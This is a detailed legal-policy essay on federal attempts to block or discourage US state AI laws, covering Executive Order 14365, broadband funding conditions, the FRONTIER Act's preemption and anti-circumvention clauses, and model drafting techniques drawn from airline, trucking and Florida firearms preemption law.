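After Congress declined to block state AI laws, President Trump tried to discourage them with powers he already had. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of their federal broadband (BEAD) funding not needed to build networks.

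The order told the task force to argue, among other things, that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. The first argument is difficult because the Supreme Court, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the farms affected were in other states. The second is also difficult, since few federal regulations apply to AI models.

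The Federal Trade Commission has tried to establish a conflict between federal law and state AI laws. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would displace a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, notes that Colorado had already repealed the law that the proposal named. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even if the commission adopts the statement, a court would still have to find that the state law conflicts with a federal statute or binding rule.

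The funding condition has a different weakness. Congress controls federal spending, and it did not make the broadband money depend on state AI laws. In Trump's first term, the Justice Department made some police grants conditional on cities helping with immigration enforcement. Most federal appeals courts that considered those conditions rejected them, though one in New York allowed them. The administration can reply that the broadband law gives the agency running the programme some discretion over how states use the money.

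No court has had to settle the question, because the agency has not released the money. About $21 billion remained after states had planned their networks, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April 2026 that guidance would come within a couple of months, but the agency had not issued it by 30 September. New Hampshire alone was waiting for nearly $200 million. States without AI laws were waiting too, so the delay was not a penalty for regulating AI. But a state considering an AI bill could not tell whether passing it would cost the state any money.

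The programme's grant terms already include a similar condition, which restricts states from enforcing certain telephone and internet laws, including net neutrality rules, against companies that receive the money. *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality* (Keith, 2026) reports that the restriction can extend to those companies' services outside the funded areas. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that California took the money anyway and said it still wanted to enforce its rules. If the agency imposes an AI condition, other states could do the same and leave it to the federal government to demand repayment.

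### The lawsuits and the Utah letter

The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April 2026. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Colorado's act was the only state law the December order named. The department's complaint argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by compelling and authorising discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). That argument depends on what the act required developers to do about race, sex and religion, so it would be little use against a compute cap or a safety-reporting law.

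Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on 14 May. The federal suit may have contributed but was not the only cause, since Colorado's legislature had already postponed the original act in August 2025, four months before Trump's order.

The department later supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The law directly restricts one ability by banning AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban while the case continued, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, 2026). So far, no court has ruled a state AI law invalid in either the Colorado or the Minnesota suit.

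On 13 October the attorney general merged the task force into a group that also coordinates prosecutions of people who misuse AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that the new group will coordinate the Justice Department's own civil lawsuits, so it can still sue states. But challenging state laws, the old task force's only job, is now one of several.

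In February 2026 the White House sent the leader of Utah's Senate a letter that may have achieved more than the lawsuits. It said the White House was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill on frontier models and considered it "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It had passed a House committee without dissent, but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The quoted passage contained no threat, and a president may lobby state legislators like anyone else. Still, Utah's senators knew about the broadband condition, which had been in force as policy for two months. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in the June primary and plans to reintroduce the bill.

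### Two narrower bills

After the Senate vote, supporters of a national standard tried to block fewer state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft could have displaced the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office also expected it to displace California's law on training-data summaries, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

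The words "specifically" and "development" both make it easier for a state to restrict AI indirectly. A tax on every large computation doesn't specifically regulate AI, even if only AI developers perform computations that large. A purchasing rule applies to buying AI rather than developing it. But 203 state legislators feared that technology companies would use the clause in court to challenge ordinary state measures. Both the narrow and the broad reading are plausible because a rule about finished models often affects how developers make them.

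Obernolte and Trahan introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. The ban has no expiry date. The sponsors aimed it at the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). California could argue that the duties in its law aren't "new" because they took effect before the bill. A court might use the summary to reject that argument, but the summary is not part of the bill.

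The second subject also covers a requirement to register or get another approval before releasing a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore block a state registry that worked as a licence for that purpose. A plain ban on models above a certain size falls outside all three subjects because it involves no disclosure, audit or report. A tax on training also falls outside them. A developer could still argue that the ban conflicted with the federal scheme, since courts can infer preemption even when a statute contains an express preemption clause. But the bill would more clearly stop a state from requiring a safety report than from banning the model.

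Section 9 leaves states free to enforce generally applicable laws that don't "target" AI developers, to regulate deployment and use, to protect minors, and to govern their own purchase and use of AI. Just Security points out that "generally applicable" seems to come from constitutional doctrines with other purposes, such as the one that protects religious practice from laws aimed at it. Courts may therefore apply the phrase in ways legislators didn't expect. They could judge a law by whether it mentions AI, who bears its burden, or why the legislature passed it. A tax on very large computations could pass the first test but fail the other two.

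The table compares how the bills would treat several state measures.

| State measure | 2025 House moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Blocked, unless breaking it was a crime | Blocked for three years | Outside the listed subjects |
| Approval required before release | Blocked, with the same exception | Probably blocked for three years | Blocked if it concerns catastrophic risk |
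| Tax on training compute | Probably blocked | Unclear | Outside the listed subjects |
| Terms for the state's own AI purchases | Probably blocked if a statute sets them | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Official's call to a cloud company | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Limit on which models hospitals may use | Blocked, with the exception for crimes | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

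The sponsors argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks cross state lines. Critics object to the bill's scope and timing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) notes that the bill would displace state laws at once, while the federal market for independent safety checks would take years to develop. Existing large developers would also have a year to publish their safety frameworks, so for some months neither state nor federal law might require one.

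### A limit on federal officials

The FRONTIER Act also has a clause against indirect restriction by the federal government. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", much as the Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models. Subsection (l) would bar every federal agency and official, including the President, from taking any other action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model because of such a risk. Another law could authorize such an action only if it expressly mentioned Section 8. A developer could ask a federal court in Washington to stop an official who ignored the rule.

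This clause covers a wide range of official acts, since "any action" can include a contract decision or a phone call. But it applies only to actions taken on the ground of catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. An official who claimed a danger on that scale would have to use section 8, but one who claimed a smaller danger, or cited foreign access to the model, could still use an export letter. Officials would therefore have more freedom when their safety reasons were weaker. The clause might not have covered Commerce's letter about Fable 5, because the government called the problem a security risk without publishing an estimate of the harm.

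The clause is also less certain to help when officials act through a cloud host, because only a developer "against which such an action is directed" may sue. A developer that lost its data centres could argue the pressure was really directed at its model, while the government would argue it had spoken only to the host.

Section 8 would let an official who used the proper procedure stop a model before any ordinary court review. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts may hear only constitutional challenges to the section or the Secretary's authority. The developer can request a hearing inside the Commerce Department, which must decide within 30 days of the request. An order that lasted 18 days, as the Fable 5 restriction did, might never reach a judge. Final orders lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding to renew them.

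The bill also limits how officials can widen restrictions without a vote. The department may raise the compute and revenue thresholds by regulation but may not lower them, so it could not use this power to bring smaller developers under the act.

### Restricting development through rules on deployment

A state that cannot regulate how developers build models may still regulate who uses them. For example, a state that wants to prevent anyone from training a model with more than 10^27 operations could forbid its hospitals, banks and schools to use such a model. Developers could still train one, but they would have fewer customers to pay for the training.

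The effect depends on how much of the market the rule covers. For example, a training run might cost $1 billion and be expected to bring in $1.2 billion from American customers after the cost of serving them, spread across states by population. California, New York and Illinois have about 21% of the population. If all three banned the model, the developer would expect about $950 million and would cancel the run. If they banned it only for users who account for a quarter of sales in those states, the developer would expect about $1.14 billion and go ahead. A single state's rule for hospitals is therefore unlikely to change what a developer builds, but a few large states acting together could stop a run without regulating training.

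The Supreme Court has sometimes rejected rules of this kind. In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004), a California agency had required operators of bus, taxi and other fleets to choose low-emission vehicles. Federal law barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, but the agency argued that it was regulating buyers, not manufacturers. The Court held 8–1 that this made no difference, because manufacturers' right to sell vehicles means little if customers may not buy them. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court unanimously held that California could not control how slaughterhouses handled sick pigs by banning the sale of the meat.

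A developer could cite both cases, but the laws in those cases lacked the FRONTIER Act's protection for state rules on use. Section 9 preserves a state's power over "deployers or users" as long as the state imposes no substantive obligation on developers about development, training, evaluation or release. A ban that applies only to hospitals imposes no such obligation directly, so the developer would have to persuade a court that losing hospitals as customers amounted to one.

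States might also defend such a rule by citing a purpose outside the federal scheme. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's halt on new nuclear plants. Federal law reserved nuclear safety to the federal government, but the Court accepted that California was worried about the cost of plants without a way to dispose of their waste. A state could similarly say that it was protecting patients from errors. That argument would be convincing for a limit on the error rate of medical advice, but much less so for a limit on training compute. A hospital can reduce errors by having a doctor check the answers, but it cannot change how much compute was used to train the model.

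The FRONTIER Act's definitions make it harder to distinguish limits on deployment, which section 9 preserves, from limits on release, which it does not. The bill defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to someone else, which is also what developers usually mean by "release", a term the bill doesn't define. When OpenAI offers a new model to the public, it acts as both developer and deployer. If a state forbade OpenAI from offering the model, the state could call its rule a limit on deployment, while OpenAI could call it a limit on release.

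Courts may have to resolve such doubts without a clear general rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption*, the Supreme Court has at times presumed that Congress did not mean to displace states' traditional powers unless it made that purpose clear. But in 2016 the Court declined to apply this presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause, so a state could not count on it here.

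### After the midterm elections

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that would replace section 9 with "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not published the full text by the end of November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte has not accepted the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him.

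Under a federal floor, a state's cap or strict licence would survive because it is more protective than a duty to publish a safety plan. Other cases would depend on how courts compared the two laws. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than the federal act but no independent audit. The state's deadline would survive if a court compared the laws duty by duty, but the entire state law might be preempted if the court compared them as a whole. Existing state laws would reduce some of the duplication between state and federal duties. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that California, New York and Illinois already let developers meet certain state duties by complying with qualifying federal rules.

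The elections made a broad ban on state AI laws unlikely in the next Congress. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and will hold 30 governorships. The introduced version of the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will lapse in January 2027. A federal minimum standard that states could exceed might pass the House, but Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump could veto the bill.

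The industry still wants one national standard. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA said that differing state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts.

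Until Congress passes a statute, state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them, and the administration can keep suing states and withholding broadband guidance. The new Congress could order the agency to release the broadband money without an AI condition. Senators from both parties have asked for the guidance, so a bill to release the money might attract more Republican votes than one about AI.

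## How to word and enforce a clause against indirect restriction

A protective statute needs an anti-circumvention clause to stop a determined official from getting around it, and Montana's right-to-compute act lacks one. Legislators can draw on five techniques to write such a clause: a broad verb, a purpose test, an effects test, a list of forbidden means, and an equal-treatment rule for generally applicable laws. The techniques differ mainly in what a developer has to prove and how much they interfere with ordinary government.

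### Five drafting techniques

The shortest clause relies on a broad verb:

> No agency may directly or indirectly restrict the development, release or use of an AI model.

A developer has to prove only that the agency acted and that its action restricted a model in some way. But the word "indirectly" has no natural limit. A school that bans phones in class indirectly restricts the use of AI, and so does a court that jails a developer's chief engineer for drunk driving. Judges won't apply the clause to every such case, so they will have to invent a limit, and nobody can know in advance what it will be.

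A purpose test asks why officials acted:

> No agency may take an action for the purpose of limiting what an AI model can do.

The developer has to prove the motive, which is especially hard when a group makes the decision. Suppose a city council passes a tax by five votes to four, and two of the five wanted to slow AI while the other three wanted the money. Limiting AI was then "a purpose" of the tax but arguably not "the purpose", even though the tax would have failed without those two votes. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), about a teacher who lost his job partly because he had called a radio station, the Supreme Court divided the burden of proof. The teacher had to show that the forbidden motive played a substantial part in the decision, and the school board could then win by showing that it would have let him go anyway. A legislature can write the same division into a statute.

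An effects test ignores motive:

> No agency may take an action that raises the cost of training or running a model by more than 10%, or delays its release by more than 30 days.

The developer now needs financial accounts, and perhaps an economist, to prove its case. The test can miss a serious threat, because a developer that loses its cloud host but finds another within a week has suffered little measurable harm. It can also miss the combined effect of several measures. Four charges that each add 9% to a developer's costs add 36% together, yet none breaks the rule. Replacing the numbers with the word "substantially" would let a court consider the total, but neither side could then predict the result.

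A list of forbidden means describes the conduct itself:

> No agency may (a) threaten a supplier for serving an AI developer; (b) make a contract depend on the contractor's use of AI outside that contract; (c) refuse, delay or attach conditions to a developer's registration; or (d) charge a tax or fee that depends on a model's training compute or test scores.

Here the developer only has to show that the agency's conduct matches an item on the list. But the list doesn't cover conduct the drafters didn't think of. A utility regulator that moved a data centre to the back of the queue for a grid connection, for example, would do none of the four things. The list may also help the regulator, because courts often infer that a legislature that named some things meant to exclude others.

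The last technique compares AI with other things:

> No agency may place a burden on AI that it does not place on comparable products and activities.

Under a clause that forbids treating AI worse than comparable products, the developer has to find a comparable product and show that the agency treats it better. As with the Internet Tax Freedom Act, the choice of comparison may decide the case. The clause would probably allow a tax on every computation above 10^26 operations, because the tax would not apply only to AI. It could also forbid a sensible rule about a danger that only AI poses, such as a state requirement to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, which the state would have no reason to apply to word processors.

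### How the techniques treat eight government acts

The table applies each sample clause, on its own, to four indirect restrictions and four ordinary acts. "Yes" means the clause would probably forbid the act. In the decision not to buy, an agency chose a cheaper product, and in the fraud case, a developer lied to customers about its model's accuracy.

| Government act | Broad verb | Purpose test | Effects test | List of means | Equal treatment |
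|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to a cloud host | Yes | Yes, with proof of motive | Only if replacing the host is slow or expensive | Yes | Unclear, because there is little to compare |
| Contract condition reaching outside the contract | Yes | Yes, with proof of motive | Probably not, because it reduces sales and leaves costs alone | Yes | Yes, if other software has no such condition |
| Discretionary registration | Yes | Yes, with proof of motive | Only after a 30-day delay | Yes | Yes, if other software needs no approval |
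| Capability-keyed tax | Yes | Yes, with proof of motive | Yes, if it adds more than 10% to costs | Yes | Yes, unless it covers all large computations |
| General sales tax | Maybe | No | Only if the rate is above 10% | No | No |
| Decision not to buy | Maybe | Only if the model's abilities were the reason | No | No | Probably not |
| Building permit | Maybe | No | Yes, if it delays a release by more than 30 days | No | No |
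| Fraud prosecution | Maybe | No | Yes, if it delays a release by more than 30 days | No | No |

The broad verb forbids every restriction in the table but also puts the legality of every ordinary government act in doubt. The purpose test leaves ordinary government alone but requires the developer to prove a motive each time. The list seems to do best only because its four items match the four restrictions in the table. If the table had a row for the grid connection, the list's entry would be "No".

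Governments use the same powers for indirect restrictions as for ordinary acts. A clause that covers every misuse of these powers therefore also covers their normal use, unless it includes a test of motive or effect, which takes time and money to apply. A clause narrow enough to work without that test will miss some indirect restrictions.

### How courts limited "related to a price, route, or service"

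The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 left fares to competition. Congress wanted to stop states from undoing deregulation with their own rules, so it used very broad wording and barred them from enforcing any law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier" (current wording, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978*, 2023). A protective statute for AI would have a similar aim.

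State attorneys general soon tried an indirect route. In 1987 their national association adopted detailed guidelines on airline advertising, which it presented as only an explanation of existing consumer law. Seven of the attorneys general then warned the major airlines that some advertisements broke the guidelines, and Texas formally notified several airlines that it intended to sue. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the 1978 act barred Texas from enforcing the fare advertising guidelines. The Court decided that a state action was "related to" fares if it had a connection with them or referred to them, even if it rested on a general law against deception. An AI statute with the same phrase could therefore block some fraud prosecutions, which is why the entry in the table is "Maybe".

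The Court also said that some state laws affect airlines in "too tenuous, remote, or peripheral a manner" for the act to displace them, and gave laws against gambling and prostitution as examples. Lower courts have had to decide which other laws qualify. In an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, a federal appeals court let passengers sue America West for allowing a visibly deranged man to board their flight. A judgment for the passengers might change how the airline trained its staff, but it wouldn't regulate the economic side of boarding.

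The Supreme Court set another limit in *American Airlines, Inc. v. Wolens* (1995), in which frequent flyers objected to the airline's retroactive changes to its programme's terms. The Court barred their claims under Illinois consumer-fraud law but let them sue for breach of contract, because the airline had chosen those obligations itself. A similar distinction in an AI statute would let customers enforce a developer's own promises about a model while preventing the state from adding to them.

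Congress extended the policy to trucking in 1994 and reused the phrase, but limited it to laws "with respect to the transportation of property". That limit was decisive in *Dan's City Used Cars, Inc. v. Pelkey* (2013). A company had towed Robert Pelkey's car and later traded it away, although his lawyer had said he wanted it back. The Supreme Court unanimously let him sue under state law because the transportation had ended before the company disposed of the car. It added that zoning rules for trucking businesses ordinarily fall outside the ban too, even though Congress listed no exception for them.

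Courts also consider whether reading a ban broadly would leave a gap in the law. Federal law had no rules on disposing of towed cars, so barring Pelkey's claims would have left owners without a remedy. The Court had accepted such a gap five years earlier in *Rowe v. New Hampshire Motor Transport Association*, when it struck down a Maine law that made tobacco sellers use delivery companies that checked the buyer's age. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed in a concurrence that the precedents required this result, but she stressed the "large regulatory gap" it left and the urgent need to fill it. Few federal rules apply to AI models, so a judge asked to read a federal ban on state AI laws broadly would face the same concern.

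Exceptions cause as much trouble as the main rule. The trucking law preserves states' "safety regulatory authority" with respect to motor vehicles. In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), a truck driver who had lost a leg in a crash sued the broker that had hired the other truck's operator despite the operator's poor safety rating. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the exception allowed his claim to proceed, because choosing a trucking company "concerns" the trucks it will use. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the case close and described "with respect to" as a "somewhat elastic phrase". The justices were still arguing over these words 32 years after Congress wrote them. SCOTUSblog had already described this area as among the most indeterminate in preemption law.

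Copying the trucking law's safety exception into an AI statute would probably leave very little for the statute to ban. The broker had warned that a broad safety exception would allow everything the trucking law otherwise banned, and the Court answered that many rules on prices and routes have nothing to do with safety. But supporters justify nearly every restriction on AI capabilities as a safety measure.

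### Florida's firearms law

Florida relies less on a broad phrase and more on penalties. Since 1987 its legislature has claimed "the whole field of regulation of firearms and ammunition" for itself, which voids city and county ordinances on the subject, as well as agency rules that no statute authorises. The Florida Legislature's current text, *Field of regulation of firearms and ammunition preempted* (2025), lists sale, taxation, storage and several other activities as part of the field.

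The word "including" makes the list safer than one presented as complete. The Florida Legislature's *Field of regulation of firearms and ammunition preempted* (2005) did not mention storage. The National Rifle Association sued South Miami over an ordinance requiring locking devices on stored guns. The trial court thought the challenge premature, according to the Florida District Court of Appeal (2002), which struck down the ordinance under the statute's general rule reserving the whole field to the state. The legislature later added storage to the list. An AI clause could likewise put a general rule first and use its list as examples.

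A city may apply ordinary zoning rules to gun shops along with other businesses, but it may not adopt zoning rules "designed for the purpose" of restricting gun sales as a way of regulating guns. Police forces may also choose their own officers' weapons, and an AI statute could similarly let agencies choose the models their own staff use.

Until 2011, a city that passed an illegal ordinance risked little more than losing it in court. That year the legislature added these penalties and remedies:

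- a fine of up to $5,000 for an official responsible for a knowing and wilful violation
- a ban, in most cases, on using public money to defend an official whom a court finds to have committed one
- dismissal, or removal by the governor, for such a violation
- a right to sue for people the measure harms and for organisations with affected members, with damages of up to $100,000 plus legal fees

The ordinance is still invalid even if officials passed it in good faith or on a lawyer's advice. The opening summary of one committee draft, the Florida Senate's *CS for CS for CS for SB 402* (2011), described a harsher rule that would have denied public money to anyone merely "charged with" a knowing violation, so even an official who won would have had to pay for the defence.

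The legislature closed two more gaps in 2021. It let people sue over policies "whether written or unwritten", and it provided that a government that withdraws a measure after someone sues still counts as the loser and owes legal fees. But the section's main ban still lists only ordinances, rules and regulations, so a city could argue that an unwritten policy can't violate it. An AI clause meant to cover telephone calls should mention informal acts in both the prohibition and the right to sue.

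Thirty municipalities, three counties and more than 70 elected officials challenged the penalties. They relied partly on legislative immunity, which normally protects lawmakers from being sued over how they vote. The Florida League of Cities and Florida Association of Counties (2021) supported the challenge, arguing that punishing officials threatened local democracy. They accepted that the state could override local rules and have courts block them. In *Fried v. State* (2023), the Florida Supreme Court voted five to one to uphold the fines, the limit on public money and the right to sue. It held that local officials' immunity comes from judge-made law, which a statute can override, and that a local government has no discretion to act in a field the legislature has closed to it. Justice Jorge Labarga dissented because judges would have to examine a legislator's reasoning to decide whether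 a violation was wilful. The trial court had rejected the governor's removal power and the state hadn't appealed that part, so the ruling did not revive it.

### A combined clause

A legislature can combine the techniques so that each covers another's weakness:

> No agency or official may take any formal or informal action for the purpose of limiting what an AI model can do or who may build, release or use it. A court must presume this purpose if the action is one of the four listed means. The agency may rebut the presumption by proving that it would have acted the same way whatever the model could do. This section does not apply to an agency's choice of products for its own work, or to a law whose burden falls mainly on activities other than AI.

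If a state taxes training compute, the developer can point to item (d) on the list, and the state then has to prove that it wanted the revenue and would have charged the same if models were less capable. This would be easier to prove if the state taxed other heavy users of computing at a similar rate. The slow grid connection isn't on the list, so the developer has to prove the regulator's motive, but the clause at least allows it to bring a case. The section doesn't cover a general sales tax as long as AI companies pay a small part of it, but it does cover a tax on all computations above 10^26 operations, because AI companies would pay nearly all of it.

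The combined clause still lets an agency refuse to buy a model for its own staff because it dislikes what the model can do. Prohibiting such refusals would let every disappointed supplier sue, and losing one customer rarely keeps a model off the market. The clause also creates paperwork, since a careful agency will record its reasons whenever it writes a contract term about AI.

### Who may sue, and how quickly

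The clause should specify who can enforce it, because federal courts have become reluctant to infer a right to sue that Congress didn't write. Florida's formula would work for AI if it also let a developer sue over pressure on its suppliers. Customers who lost access should probably have the same right. A popular model could have millions of customers, so the statute might send all the claims to one court. A developer suing state officials under the state's own act will normally have to use the state courts, because the Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst State School & Hospital v. Halderman* (1984) that federal courts can't order state officials to follow state law.

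Speed often matters more to a developer than money. In *Morales* the airlines got a court order before Texas sued them. The Court allowed this because Texas was about to act and could seek a new penalty for each repeated advertisement, so no airline could safely break the rule once to test it. But the Court narrowed the order, which had barred the states from restricting "any aspect" of the airlines' fares, routes or services, because the officials had threatened action only over fare advertising. A developer should therefore expect an order to cover only what officials have already threatened to do.

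Anthropic obtained its first order against the Pentagon 17 days after suing. That was fast by ordinary standards, but a small developer without a host might lose most of its customers in that time. A statute could require a hearing within seven days and tell judges to treat the loss of computing or market access as irreparable harm, which a plaintiff otherwise has to prove. A judge might then rule on a dangerous model before anyone had examined it properly. Having the early order block only the official's threat would reduce that risk, because the host could still suspend the model for its own reasons.

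### Records, money and immunity

Proof of coercion usually depends on what an official said in private. A legislature could require any official who contacts a supplier about a particular developer or model to record the date, the people involved and the request, and to send the developer a copy within ten days. Similarly, in many Federal Communications Commission proceedings, a company that lobbies the staff in person must file a summary within two business days. Because some officials would ignore the duty or use a private phone, the statute could let a court presume that the developer's account of any unrecorded call is correct. Criminal investigators would need to be allowed to send the copy later, so that a suspect didn't learn of their inquiries.

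Florida's $100,000 limit on damages would mean little to a large developer. Anthropic lost three deals worth more than $180 million after the Pentagon's announcements, and the limit is less than 0.1% of that. But if damages were unlimited, one lost case could cost a small city more than its annual budget. Awarding legal fees is a better incentive in most cases because it lets small developers afford to sue.

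A government can often avoid paying a challenger's legal fees by dropping a restriction before a final judgment. In *Buckhannon v. West Virginia* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff generally can't recover fees under federal fee laws if the defendant changes course without a court order. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), it applied the same rule to drivers who had won a temporary order before Virginia repealed the law they were challenging. The Commerce Department withdrew its export restriction on Fable 5 a week after Legion Legaltech sued. Under a rule like Florida's, the company could have claimed its fees even if the lawsuit didn't influence the withdrawal, which seems too generous. Requiring 30 days' notice before a suit, except when a restriction takes effect at once, would give an agency a chance to correct an honest mistake without owing fees.

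Immunity limits what a statute can achieve with damages. Congress can let developers seek court orders against state officials, but under *Seminole Tribe v. Florida* (1996) it generally can't use its power over commerce to make a state itself pay damages. Cities don't have that immunity. A state legislature can waive the state's immunity and, as *Fried* shows, may be able to remove local lawmakers' immunity, but that doesn't mean the legislature should make officials pay personally for every violation.

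### Strong clauses and real dangers

The main objection to a strong clause is that it may deter officials from dealing with a real danger. Suppose a state security officer thinks there is a 2% chance that a newly released model will enable an attack on hospitals costing $1 billion. Warning the cloud host that night would save the public $20 million on average. The officer gains nothing from giving the warning but risks a fine, legal bills and perhaps dismissal if a court later rules that the warning was an unlawful threat, so a cautious officer might wait for legal advice.

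Florida offers some evidence for this concern. The cities and counties in *Fried* sued without enacting any of the measures they wanted, although the fines applied only to knowing and wilful violations. At least one of those measures was lawful. The trial court declared that counties could pass rules to enforce the background checks and waiting periods that the state constitution expressly lets them require, and nobody appealed. According to Florida Politics' *State Supreme Court rejects local governments suit against penalties*, no local government was facing discipline for gun restrictions when the decision came out. The penalties probably stopped most violations, but they also seem to have discouraged some lawful measures. Local gun laws differ from AI emergencies, though, because a council can usually wait for a court to rule.

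A general exception for national security would solve the officer's problem by removing most of the protection. Officials could invoke it for any powerful model, and judges tend to defer to them, as the appeals court did when it read one of the two definitions of "supply chain risk" broadly. A defined emergency power gives the officer a lawful way to act quickly without exempting everyone else:

> The director may suspend a model for up to 14 days on strong evidence that it would substantially help an attack likely to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, if no lesser measure would be enough. The director must give the developer written reasons within 48 hours and file the order in court within five days. A court may extend the order once, for up to 60 days.

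In their comments on California's draft report, Weil and colleagues propose a similar standard for open-source models. They would generally exempt these models, but allow a restriction if the government showed that the models materially increased a specific risk, that milder measures wouldn't control it, and that the restriction was narrowly tailored. A court could still review a restriction based on classified evidence, because a judge can read the evidence in private and the developer can send a lawyer with a security clearance.

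The statute should also protect officials who use the emergency procedure in good faith, even if a court later overturns the order. It can reserve personal fines for officials who make threats and hide them. It should state that officials may lawfully tell a cloud company about a danger as long as they make no threat. The security officer could then call the host that night, describe the attack and let the company decide what to do, while the director prepared an order in case the company did nothing.

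An expiry date works only if officials can't renew the measure indefinitely. American presidents have to renew a national emergency every year, yet the one declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than four decades later. If a measure could be extended only once, and only by a court, the government would have to ask the legislature for a lasting restriction. The ban on indirect restriction itself should probably have a fixed review date but no expiry date. Officials will find means that the drafters didn't list, so the legislature needs a regular occasion to add them. But the protection shouldn't lapse because lawmakers ran out of time.

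Emergency powers also have weaknesses. The threshold of 50 people excludes a model that helps thieves empty thousands of bank accounts, so officials would have to deal with that through fraud law or a new statute. An official who disliked a model could also exaggerate its danger to get it removed, and the developer would lose several days of business before a judge saw the evidence. That loss matters, but it is less harmful than a secret threat with no time limit, or a security officer who sees an attack coming and is afraid to call anyone about it.
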